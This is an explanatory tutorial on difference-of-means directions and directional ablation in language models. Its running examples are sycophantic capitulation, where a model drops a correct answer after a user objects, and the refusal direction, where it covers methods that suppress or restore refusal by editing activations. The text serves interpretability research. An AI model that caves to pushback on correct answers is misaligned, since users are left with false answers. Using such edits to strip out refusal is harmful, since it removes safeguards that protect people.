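# Difference-of-Means Directions and Directional Ablation: Testing Whether One Direction Carries a Behaviour in a Language Model

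## Activations, directions and what it means for one to carry a behaviour

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. It computes very long lists of numbers to get from the text to those probabilities, and mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what these numbers do. One of the field's standard methods has two steps. Researchers first run the model on examples that show some behaviour and on examples that do not, average its internal numbers over each group, and subtract one average from the other to get a difference-of-means direction. They then delete that direction from the model's internal state while it runs, which is called directional ablation, and see whether the behaviour goes away. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues,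 2024) applied this method to refusal, the behaviour of chat models when they turn down harmful requests, and later studies have used the same method on other behaviours.

Deleting a direction takes simple arithmetic, but interpreting the result is harder, because a behaviour can weaken afterwards for reasons that have little to do with that direction.

Someone asks a chat model which planet is the largest, and it answers Jupiter. The person replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Sometimes the model apologises and says Saturn instead. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) use the term capitulation for dropping a correct answer because the user objected. They call an exchange a flip if the model starts out correct and then commits to a wrong answer, and a hold if it stays correct. An abandonment is a second reply that settles on no clear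 answer.

### The residual stream and the components that use it

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model converts each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and this starting vector is the token's embedding. In small models the list may hold a few hundred numbers and in large ones tens of thousands, according to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer contains an attention block followed by an MLP block, short for multilayer perceptron, and neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. In the notation of Arditi and colleagues, with $i$ for the token's position and $l$ for the layer:

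$$\mathbf{x}_i^{(1)} = \mathrm{Embed}(t_i)$$

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} = \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(\mathbf{x}_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad \mathbf{x}_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)})$$

The equations leave out some details, such as a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Expanding them shows that the vector at any layer is the embedding plus everything that earlier blocks have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. Here, an activation is the model's vector for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model turns the final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

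An attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, and their outputs are added together. A head moves information from one token's stream to another's. An MLP block works on one token at a time. In the Jupiter exchange, the model's first answer and the user's objection occupy different tokens, so only attention can bring them together. Heads can move information from both into the last token before the second reply, which makes that token a natural place to look for signs of what the model is about to do.

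Heads, MLP blocks and the individual neurons inside MLP blocks are all called components. A component "reads" from the residual stream by multiplying the activation by a matrix of learned weights, and "writes" to it by adding a vector. Because components can change the stream only by adding to it, whatever one component writes stays there until another cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this by reading a quantity and writing its negative. So one component may push the model towards giving in while another pushes against it, and the layers above receive only the total.

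### Directions and dot products

There is no reason to expect any single number in the list, such as the 2,000th, to stand for willingness to give in. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. The individual numbers therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, so researchers look for directions, which can involve many of the numbers at once.

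A direction is a unit vector with as many entries as the activation, scaled so that the squares of its entries sum to one. The dot product of an activation and a direction is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It measures how much of the activation lies along the direction.

Two numbers are enough to show this. Let the direction be $\hat{\mathbf{r}} = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length one because $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$, and let the activation be $\mathbf{x} = (2, 1)$. Then

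$$\hat{\mathbf{r}} \cdot \mathbf{x} = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.$$

The activation lies two units along the direction. Subtracting that part leaves $(2, 1) - 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$, which has a dot product of zero with the direction. Every activation splits in this way into a part along the direction and a part at right angles to it. The activation $(1, -2)$ has a dot product of $-1$ with the direction, so its part along the direction points the opposite way. If $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ were a capitulation direction, we would hope to find dot products like 2 before flips and like $-1$ before holds.

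The two usual interventions change an activation along the direction. Activation addition, also called steering, adds a multiple of the direction. Adding three units turns $(2, 1)$ into $(3.8, 3.4)$ and raises the dot product from 2 to 5. Directional ablation subtracts the activation's existing component along the direction, which turns $(2, 1)$ into $(0.8, -0.6)$ and lowers the dot product to 0.

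A model's components also compute dot products, since multiplying an activation by a matrix takes its dot product with each row. A head or a neuron can therefore compute the amount of an activation along some direction in a single step, which is some reason to look for behaviours in directions before looking in more complicated structures.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a direction for reading a property and a direction for adding it are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of equal length. If we measure the second coordinate in units half as large, its values double. The second entry of a vector to be added must then double too, while that of a vector for reading must halve to keep the readout the same. The vector that best distinguishes flips from holds is therefore not necessarily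 the one that best produces flips. Yao and colleagues note that Arditi and colleagues add their vector at its full length, which affects the result, but rescale it to length one before ablating, where only the line it lies on matters. They regard both operations as legitimate but object that "the refusal direction" is then a name for two different things.

### The linear representation hypothesis

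These methods rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the model as adjusting "sliders" along a great many directions at once as it processes an input. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) explains that a model with more concepts to represent than it has dimensions can use directions that are only nearly at right angles, which causes some interference between concepts. A dot product with one direction then includes a small contribution from the directions it overlaps with, and deleting that direction also removes a small part of them.

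The idea that networks represent features as directions, known as the linear representation hypothesis, is still a hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted five papers that had used the term by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025, many of which assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method. The survey distinguishes a strong version, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. The strong version looks false, because language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that isn't a direction can be treated as an exception.

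Their remedy is to state the hypothesis for one model, one place in the model, one feature and one set of data. For capitulation, the hypothesis might be that in this model, at this layer, on these trivia questions, a linear readout can tell activations that precede flips from activations that precede holds. This claim could fail, and confirming it would not show that it holds for a different model or for users who dispute a line of code. Lee and colleagues also insist on separating the formation of a representation, which means that one can read the feature from the activation, from its use, which means that later computation draws on it to produce the output. Most of the confusion about directions and behaviours starts when people treat evidence of formation as evidence of use.

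### Four claims about one direction

Suppose someone has found a candidate direction for capitulation. They might mean any of four things in saying that it "carries" the behaviour.

| The direction is | In the case of capitulation |
|---|---|
| readable | The dot product with the direction tells coming flips from coming holds, on new questions too |
| sufficient | Adding the direction makes the model drop correct answers it would have kept |
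| necessary | Removing the direction makes the model keep correct answers it would have dropped |
| specific | Removing other directions, with as much disturbance to the model, does not have the same effect |

Readability is the easiest to establish and implies the least. The residual stream keeps whatever components write to it, including much that later components may not need. For example, the stream might record that the user sounds irritated. If the model also happens to capitulate more often to irritated users, that record would predict flips even if the model didn't use it to choose an answer. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such representations epiphenomenal, meaning that they are present in the activations but have no causal connection to the output. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) similarly defines decodability as showing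 that information is readable at a site, but not whether the model uses that readout. Aamir and Bin Adil stress that statistical significance doesn't establish use either, since a direction can carry real information about the outcome without helping to cause it.

Adding the direction is a causal test, so a success tells us more. It shows that the model's behaviour responds when an experimenter adds the direction, but not that the model ordinarily uses that direction to produce the behaviour. A large addition can move an activation far outside the range that ordinary text produces, and Che and Li (2026) warn in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* that such an edit may recruit downstream pathways the model does not ordinarily use. For example, adding a large multiple of a direction for apologising might make the model retract its answer about Jupiter, even if its ordinary capitulation doesn't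 depend on that direction.

For this reason Che and Li call successful steering "control". They reserve "sufficiency" for a stricter test, which replaces the feature's value in an activation with its value on a real input that shows the behaviour. This distinction is useful, but the looser usage is common. For example, *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) describes addition as a test of sufficiency and ablation as evidence of necessity. "Sufficient" in the table has this looser sense, with a qualification from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text on deep learning, that steering suggests sufficiency in a context and ablation suggests necessity on a distribution of inputs.

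A direction can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows why with two toy circuits, an AND gate and an OR gate. The paper is about copying activations from one run of a model into another, but the same reasoning applies to adding and removing directions. In an AND gate, a model might capitulate only when a signal for the objection and a signal for doubt about the answer are both present. Removing either signal stops the capitulation, but adding only one doesn't cause it. In an OR gate, either signal is enough, so adding one causes capitulation, but removing one when both are present changes nothing. Real models contain OR-like arrangements, including backup heads that take over when other heads are disrupted. A removal with no effect is therefore weaker evidence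 against a direction than it seems.

When removing a direction does change the behaviour, the opposite worry is that the change may come from disrupting the model more generally. Ablation changes activations, sometimes a great deal, and a model in an unfamiliar state may behave differently whether or not the direction carries the behaviour. Capitulation is quite vulnerable to this because, to flip, the model has to process the objection, abandon its first answer and state a different one. Damage to any of these abilities lowers the number of flips. For example, a model that can no longer use the user's second message will keep answering Jupiter, and it will be scored the same as a model that holds firm.

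Showing that an effect is specific to one direction requires comparing it with the effects of other directions. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of the direction that governs which language a model writes in, argues that if perturbation alone explained the effect of adding a direction, adding random directions of equal length should produce comparable changes. The same reasoning applies to removal. If deleting an unrelated direction reduces flips just as much, the drop shows that the model is fragile and that the capitulation direction has no particular role.

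A direction is load-bearing if the model uses it to produce a behaviour. The direction must be necessary, so that removing it changes the behaviour, and specific, so that a comparable disturbance elsewhere does not. The definition does not depend on whether the behaviour can be read from the direction, or whether adding the direction is enough to produce the behaviour. For example, one input to an AND gate can be load-bearing even though turning it on alone does nothing.

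Published usage is less strict. Arditi and colleagues describe their refusal direction as "both necessary and sufficient", which covers the effects of removing and adding it but not whether another direction would have worked as well. Aamir and Bin Adil use "causally load-bearing" in their title and include a negative control in which they ablate a rejected direction. They argue, soundly, that if this also changed behaviour, the intervention would be disturbing the model in some generic way. But the rejected direction belongs to a different, smaller model, so the control cannot show how the larger model would respond to losing another of its own directions.

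Even in the strict sense, a direction can be load-bearing to different degrees, since removing it may abolish a behaviour or only make it rarer. Other directions may also matter just as much. Quirke notes that showing a component is necessary does not identify what information it carries or why the model needs it, and the same is true of directions. A load-bearing direction for capitulation might encode deference to the user, doubt about the answer, or simply the fact that somebody has objected.

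## Extracting a direction from the difference between two averages

Subtracting one average from another is the usual way to get a candidate direction. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a paper on steering models from one word towards another, calls this the "standard recipe".

### The procedure

The recipe starts with a contrast set, which is a group of examples with the behaviour and a group without it. For capitulation, these might be 100 exchanges that ended in a flip and 100 that ended in a hold. The researcher runs the model on every example and records one activation from each, always at the same layer and the same token position. If $\mathbf{x}_1, \dots, \mathbf{x}_n$ are the activations with the behaviour and $\mathbf{y}_1, \dots, \mathbf{y}_m$ those without it, the rest is arithmetic:

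$$\boldsymbol{\mu}^+ = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{x}_i, \qquad \boldsymbol{\mu}^- = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{y}_j, \qquad \mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}^+ - \boldsymbol{\mu}^-, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{r}} = \frac{\mathbf{r}}{\lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert}$$

The last step divides the difference by its own length, so that $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ has length one.

In a small example, two activations with the behaviour are $(4,5,1)$ and $(6,7,3)$, and two without it are $(1,3,1)$ and $(3,1,3)$. The averages are $(5,6,2)$ and $(2,2,2)$, and their difference is $(3,4,0)$. Its length is $\sqrt{9+16+0} = 5$, so the unit direction is $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The dot products with this direction are 6.4 and 9.2 for the examples with the behaviour, and 3.0 and 2.6 for the others. Within each group, the third number varies as much as the first, but it takes the same values in both groups, so it drops out of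 the difference.

When examples come in pairs, many researchers subtract within each pair and then average the differences. Pairing the activations in the order given yields $(3,2,0)$ and $(3,6,0)$, which again average to $(3,4,0)$. When the groups are the same size, every pairing gives the same average, so any benefit of pairing comes from which examples it puts into the two groups.

Because examples differ in length, "the same token position" means the position with the same role in the text. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) takes the activation at the position that holds the answer in both members of a pair. Another common choice is the last token of the prompt. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) uses that position to study when a Llama model responds to an awkward request with a clarifying question instead of an answer.

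The choice of token position can matter a good deal. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada." They first copied activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one, to see which positions changed the model's true-or-false answer. One important group of activations was at the statement's last word and the full stop after it. They used the full stop because the largest variation at the last word sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether or not they were true.

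Much of the current practice goes back to two papers from late 2023: Marks and Tegmark's, and *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* by Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023). Panickssery and colleagues wrote two copies of each multiple-choice question, one ending in the answer letter that shows a behaviour and one ending in the letter for the opposite answer, and recorded activations at the letter. They did this for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, and added the resulting vectors to the model's activations as it generated text.

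### Mean differences and probes

A researcher could instead train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. A logistic probe estimates the probability that an activation $\mathbf{x}$ comes from an example with the behaviour, using the formula $1/(1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)})$. Training adjusts the weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The weight vector is also a direction, and it often differs from the mean difference.

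The covariance-corrected direction is $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}(\boldsymbol{\mu}^+ - \boldsymbol{\mu}^-)$, where the covariance matrix $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ records how much each number in the activation varies within the groups and which numbers vary together. Linear discriminant analysis, which dates from 1936, uses the same direction. Marks and Tegmark prove that a logistic probe with unlimited data finds this direction if both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance. When the variation within the groups is equal in all directions, the correction doesn't change the direction, so the probe and the mean difference agree. They differ when the groups also vary along some other direction that is not at right angles to the mean difference.

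In the four-point example, the mean difference is far from the direction that best separates the groups. Within each group, the first and third numbers rise together by two. Subtracting the third from the first cancels this variation, leaving exactly 3 for both examples with the behaviour and exactly 0 for both without. The direction $(1,0,-1)$ therefore separates the groups perfectly, with no spread within either, whereas scores along the mean difference are 6.4 and 9.2 within one group. But $(1,0,-1)$ gives as much weight to the third number, which has the same average in both groups, as to the first, and no weight to the second, on which the groups differ most.

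The covariance-corrected direction leans the same way. Averaging over the four examples gives

$$\boldsymbol{\Sigma} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has no inverse, because two of the numbers move in lockstep. Real activations have the same problem whenever they contain more numbers than there are examples. A common remedy, ridge regularisation, adds a small amount to each diagonal entry. Adding 0.1 here gives a unit direction of about $(0.73, 0.17, -0.66)$, some 55 degrees away from the mean difference.

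So a probe that classifies well can still give a poor direction for changing behaviour. Training favours any weight that cancels noise, even a weight on a number unrelated to the behaviour. Adding $(1,0,-1)$ to an activation lowers the third number, which is unrelated to the behaviour, and deleting that direction leaves the group averages 4 units apart in the second number. For this reason, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, built their directions from averages rather than from their probes' weights.

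Marks and Tegmark compared the mean difference with a logistic probe on LLaMA-2 models. They took directions from statements about cities and used them to change whether the model labelled statements about Spanish vocabulary as true or false, adding the direction to activations for false statements and subtracting it for true ones. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements as true as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse. In the model with 13 billion parameters, the mean difference scored 0.77 for turning false into true and 0.90 for turning true into false. The probe scored 0.13 and 0.19, although the two classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the model with 70 billion parameters, most of the advantage was gone. The mean difference scored 0.58 and 0.89, and the probe scored 0.55 and 0.99.

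The comparison is a little unfair to the probe. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement raises its score, on that vector's own probe, to that of the average true statement. The probe's vector is then only as long as the part of the mean difference that lies along it, so it is shorter than the mean difference unless the two directions coincide. In the four-point example, the vector along $(1,0,-1)$ would have length 2.1, against 5 for the mean difference. Some of the gap in the smaller model may therefore come from the difference in vector length.

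*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made a much broader comparison, with 500 concepts and two Gemma models at two layers each. It measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept gets a higher score than a random example without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The mean difference reached 0.942 and a linear probe 0.940, with no significant difference between them. As steering vectors, however, the mean difference scored 0.239 and the probe 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 2. Both scores are poor compared with the 0.894 achieved by asking for the concept in the prompt, but the mean difference still scored more than twice as high as the probe.

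I would not read much into the tie on detection, because the task is easy enough that a classifier that only counted words got 0.914. Truth is harder to detect, and *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found logistic regression more accurate than the mean difference at detecting it. A probe is a sensible choice for someone who only wants to read a property, and the main reason to choose the mean difference is its use in interventions.

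### Why the mean difference works as a handle

*Diff-in-means concept editing is worst-case optimal* (2023), a post by Nora Belrose for the research group EleutherAI, explains Marks and Tegmark's result mathematically. It supposes that the model reads a concept from the activation by taking the activation's dot product with a vector $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ and adding a constant. Nobody knows $\boldsymbol{\beta}$, the researcher's labels may contain errors, and the model's concept may only resemble the researcher's. Belrose assumes only that this readout predicts the labels better than a constant guess.

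It follows that $\boldsymbol{\beta} \cdot \mathbf{r} > 0$, because a readout whose average is no higher in the group with the behaviour cannot beat a constant guess. Nothing more follows about $\boldsymbol{\beta}$, since any vector with $\boldsymbol{\beta} \cdot \mathbf{r} > 0$ can beat a constant guess after suitable rescaling.

The researcher then chooses a unit vector $\mathbf{u}$ to add, which changes the readout by $\mathbf{u} \cdot \boldsymbol{\beta}$ per unit added. If $\mathbf{u}$ has any part at right angles to $\mathbf{r}$, $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ might point so strongly against that part that the edit lowers the readout instead of raising it. For example, $\boldsymbol{\beta} = (0.6, 0.8, 1)$ meets the condition in the four-point example. Adding $(1,0,-1)$ changes this readout by $0.6 - 1 = -0.4$, while adding the mean-difference direction raises it by $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$. Belrose calls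 the mean-difference direction worst-case optimal because it is the only one that raises every readout that meets the condition. A later EleutherAI post derives a similar result for erasing a concept.

The guarantee covers only a linear readout at the chosen layer, not what the model then writes. It also takes the labels as given. If the examples with the behaviour are also longer, a readout of length beats a constant guess too, and the theorem applies to length just as it does to the behaviour.

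### Whether another sample gives the same direction

An average of 50 activations contains some noise, and across the thousands of numbers in each activation, that noise can add up to a large part of the difference. One check is to split the contrast set in half, extract a direction from each half and compare the two, usually by their cosine. For unit vectors, the cosine is the dot product. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles, and nearly always close to 0 for two random directions in a space with this many dimensions.

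Jalal-Kamali used 100 requests that conflict mildly with common values, such as asking for a message with an unkind premise. Llama-3.3-70B responded to 42 of them with a clarifying question. The mean differences computed from two halves of 50 requests each had a cosine similarity of 0.82. Directions fitted with ridge regularisation on the same halves had a cosine similarity of only 0.29, although they separated new requests about as well (AUROC 0.96 and 0.91, against 0.89 and 0.96 for the mean differences). With 8,192 numbers per activation and only 50 examples, many directions can separate the requests that led to a clarifying question from those that didn't, so accuracy alone is weak evidence that a direction is the right one.

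The directions computed from the two halves of the data have a cosine of 0.82 with each other. If their errors are independent, the errors will be roughly at right angles in so large a space, and each direction will be closer to the one that unlimited data would give than to the other half's, with a cosine of about the square root of 0.82, or 0.91. The same estimate for the ridge-regularised direction is 0.54.

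Using more pairs makes the estimated direction more stable, up to a point. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) computed mean differences from subsets of 36 datasets and compared each with the direction from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. Jalal-Kamali's test is stricter because its halves share no examples.

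Averaging keeps what the examples have in common, which for some contrast sets may be very little, so a stable average may still describe no individual example well. Mehrafarin and Konstas built a separate direction for each reasoning question, from internal states that did or did not lead the model to the correct answer. Turning the model's state towards the question's own direction raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 46% to 85% across 25 tasks. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy fell back to 46%. Since they used the correct answers to sort the states, each direction may largely have encoded the answer to its own question, and these differing answers would cancel out when averaged.

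### Confounds and matched pairs

A stable direction can also reflect confounds, meaning other differences between the two groups. Averaging removes variation that is the same in both groups but keeps everything that differs systematically. Suppose the third number in the four-point example tracks the length of the text, and the examples with the behaviour are all longer, so that their third numbers are 3 and 5 instead of 1 and 3. The difference becomes $(3,4,2)$ and the unit direction about $(0.56, 0.74, 0.37)$. Each half of the data would give a similar direction, with length mixed into it. Deleting that direction would also delete some of the information about length.

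Topic, length and difficulty are the obvious confounds. Difficulty is a particular problem for capitulation, since a model presumably gives up its answer more readily on questions it can barely answer. Aamir and Bin Adil compared flips and holds on the same question because the direction might otherwise separate easy questions from hard ones.

Some confounds are harder to spot. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with the concept and the model under study wrote those without it, so the groups differ in authorship as well as in the concept. Jalal-Kamali tested for a confound in the prompts. A probe on the 70-billion-parameter model predicted clarifying questions with a balanced accuracy of 0.87. An identical probe on a one-billion-parameter model, which had not produced any of the responses, still reached 0.72. The small model's activations can only reflect the requests, and the ambiguous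 requests were the ones that drew clarifying questions. The larger model's direction therefore probably reflects, in part, ambiguity in the request.

The standard way to keep irrelevant differences out of the direction is to use matched pairs, whose members differ only in the factor of interest. Everything else contributes equally to both averages and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. *AutoLexSteer* does this for near-synonyms. To find a direction from "bank" to "treasury", it builds two lists of clues that both contain money and finance. The lists differ only in their remaining clues, such as "teller" for "bank" and "bonds" for "treasury".

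Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, measured how much matching matters. They studied three reasons for a model to decline to answer: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and a harmful request. Earlier work on refusal had taken harmful and harmless requests from separate collections, which differ in many ways besides harmfulness. Itai and colleagues instead made pairs by filling a slot in a shared template. For example, they paired "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?", which could refer to more than one film, with the same question about "the 2006 film". With 64 pairs for each reason, directions from matched pairs consistently had a larger effect on how often Qwen3-4B declined to answer than directions from separate collections.

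The result is convincing within its limits, but the test favoured the matched directions because its questions came from the same templates as the prompts used to compute them. The matching is also less strict than the term suggests for harmful requests. One pair contrasts picking a lock with drafting a weekly meal plan, which keeps the wording of the request the same but changes its topic.

Even a single-token difference can introduce a confound. In Panickssery and colleagues' pairs, the two copies of a question end in different letters, and the activations always separate by letter. If the answer showing the behaviour were always A, the direction would partly represent the letter A. Making that answer A in half the pairs and B in the other half cancels this effect. Similarly, when Marks and Tegmark wrote false statements about cities, they drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often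 each country appeared in the true statements, so that ending in "China" did not make a statement more likely to be true.

They also tried adding the negation of every statement. A model might represent only that Beijing and China are closely associated, which goes with truth in "Beijing is in China" but with falsehood in "Beijing is not in China". Including both kinds of statement in the contrast set tends to cancel this association. For the 13-billion-parameter model, this raised the mean difference's scores from 0.77 and 0.90 to 0.85 and 0.97. But when they combined statements that one number is larger than another with statements that it is smaller, the scores fell from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53, and they had no explanation for the drop. Balancing a contrast set is good practice, but it evidently doesn't always improve the scores.

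Matching can't separate things that always occur together. Marks and Tegmark concede that they can't distinguish truth from common belief, because all their statements are uncontroversial. Likewise, if a model capitulates only when it has come to doubt its answer, no choice of pairs will separate a direction for capitulation from one for doubt.

### Choosing a layer and a position

The procedure yields one direction for every combination of layer and position. Five positions in a model with 32 layers give 160 candidates, and most will be of little use. Early layers may not have computed the relevant property yet. In the Llama 2 models that Panickssery and colleagues studied, examples began to separate by behaviour about a third of the way through the layers, sometimes suddenly from one layer to the next. When they steered at each layer in turn, the effect in the smaller model was largest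 around layer 13.

Arditi and colleagues turned the choice into an explicit procedure for refusal, using validation examples that they had kept out of the averages. A candidate had to meet three conditions:

- Adding it makes the model inclined to refuse harmless requests.
- Removing it barely changes the model's output on harmless requests. Their measure was the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the removal. This is zero when the probabilities are identical, and they required an average below 0.1.
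- It does not come from the last fifth of the layers.

Among the candidates that passed, they took the one whose removal reduced refusal the most.

They excluded the late layers because directions there may represent particular output words. Refusals tend to begin with the same few words, such as "I cannot". A direction that promotes the word "I" would be mistaken for a refusal direction, since removing it would stop the model from opening a refusal in the usual way, even if the model handled the request no differently. The limit on KL divergence rules out candidates whose removal disrupts the model generally, at least on the prompts they tried.

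Selecting a direction by its effects is a kind of fitting. The best of 160 candidates will look good on 32 validation examples partly by luck, so its effect should be measured on fresh examples, as Arditi and colleagues did. Panickssery and colleagues compared layers on the same held-out questions that they used to report effects, so their figures for the best layer probably overstate the effect a little. Selection also makes it unfair to compare the chosen direction with a single unselected random direction.

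*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) instead fixes the direction, layer, position and strength before looking at any test answers. Jalal-Kamali chose layer 40 of 80 because it was in the middle of the range where the probe was most accurate and left half the layers to process the change. Fixing these choices in advance makes a good result less likely to be luck, but it also makes a failure harder to interpret, because a different layer might have worked.

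## Removing a direction at one layer or at every layer

Written as a formula, directional ablation turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ into

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{x}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is the unit direction. Repeating the operation does nothing more, because nothing is left along the direction to subtract. The vector must have length one. With the raw mean difference $(3,4,0)$ in place of the unit vector, the formula would subtract 32 times $(3,4,0)$ from the activation $(4,5,1)$, which pushes it far off in the opposite direction.

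In the four-point example, ablating the mean-difference direction from $(4,5,1)$ gives

$$(4,5,1) - 6.4\times(0.6,0.8,0) = (0.16,-0.12,1).$$

The other example with the behaviour becomes $(0.48,-0.36,3)$, and the two without it become $(-0.8,0.6,1)$ and $(1.44,-1.08,3)$. Both groups now average $(0.32,-0.24,2)$, although their averages were five units apart before. Removing the mean-difference direction always makes the two averages equal, because they differ only along that direction. The individual activations still differ, so a new probe might still tell the groups apart.

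### Zero and other reference values

Ablation sets every activation to zero along the direction. In the example, the group with the behaviour averages 7.8 and the group without it averages 2.8. Lowering an activation from 7.8 to 2.8 would therefore be enough to bring it to the usual level for examples without the behaviour. Ablation lowers it by another 2.8, to a value below all four examples. It also changes the activations of examples that never showed the behaviour.

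This overshoot can inflate an effect. Subtracting 7.8 removes the difference between the groups and then steers a further 2.8 units the same way, so if the behaviour disappears, the extra steering may be partly responsible. Zeroing can also understate an effect. If every activation had 6.8 less along the direction, the group averages would be 1 and −4, still five units apart. Zeroing would then move an average example with the behaviour by only one unit, and the behaviour might well persist even if the model relied on the direction.

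Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, made this objection soon after the first refusal experiments. They point out that activations often lie far from zero, and that the typical level of most behaviours in a network is not "none". An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and their remedy is to add a constant $c$ back along the direction:

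$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{x}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}} + c\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

This method sets $c$ to the average component along the direction for examples without the behaviour, which is 2.8 here. The activation $(4,5,1)$ then becomes $(1.84,2.12,1)$, and both groups average $(2,2,2)$, the original average of the group without the behaviour. The method can also control the behaviour, rather than only remove it, by adding $\alpha$ times the mean difference. An $\alpha$ of 0 gives the average level without refusal, and an $\alpha$ of 1 gives the average level with refusal.

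Marshall and colleagues tried this on ten models, editing every token at one layer near the middle of the network. In Llama 3 8B, refusal depended more on $\alpha$ and less on the prompt than when they only added the mean difference. In Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network that carries a running state from token to token, zeroing the direction produced a jumble of digits and word fragments, while the version with a reference value produced coherent text. After inspecting the activations, they concluded that zeroing was too strong an intervention in this model, though not in Llama 2.

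That result comes from a single model, and they also found that a badly chosen layer can produce nonsense. Still, it suggests that a change in behaviour after zeroing may be due to where the activation ended up. Dang and Ngo (2026) found in *Centered Ablation* that last-layer activations share a large common part far from zero. Removing this part from the direction before ablating cut the rate of collapsed text in Gemma-2-9B from 50% to 1%.

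The best value of $c$ depends on the purpose. For Llama 3 8B, Marshall and colleagues got the firmest control with $\alpha$ at −0.5 and 1.5, somewhat beyond the two averages. In the four-point example, −0.5 corresponds to a level of 0.3, which is almost zero. Overshooting can therefore suppress a behaviour more completely, which is useful for controlling the model. But it also brings back the extra steering, which makes it less suitable for testing whether the model needs the direction.

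Besides the average without the behaviour, another candidate for the neutral value is the midpoint between two contrasting examples. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses this midpoint, so by its definition zeroing is neutral only if the midpoint is zero. In the four-point example, the midpoint between the group averages is 5.3. Setting every activation to 2.8 tests whether the model then behaves as it does on examples without the behaviour. Setting them all to 5.3 removes the distinction between the groups without favouring either.

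### Removing half, or twice as much

Multiplying the subtracted part by a strength $s$ gives a family of interventions:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - s\,(\mathbf{x}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

| Strength $s$ | Average with the behaviour | Average without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 7.8 | 2.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 (partial ablation) | 3.9 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 1 (ordinary ablation) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
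| 2 (double ablation) | −7.8 | −2.8 | −5 |

Partial ablation helps when full ablation damages the model's text. Trying several strengths can also show whether the behaviour fades gradually or changes only when the text starts to degrade.

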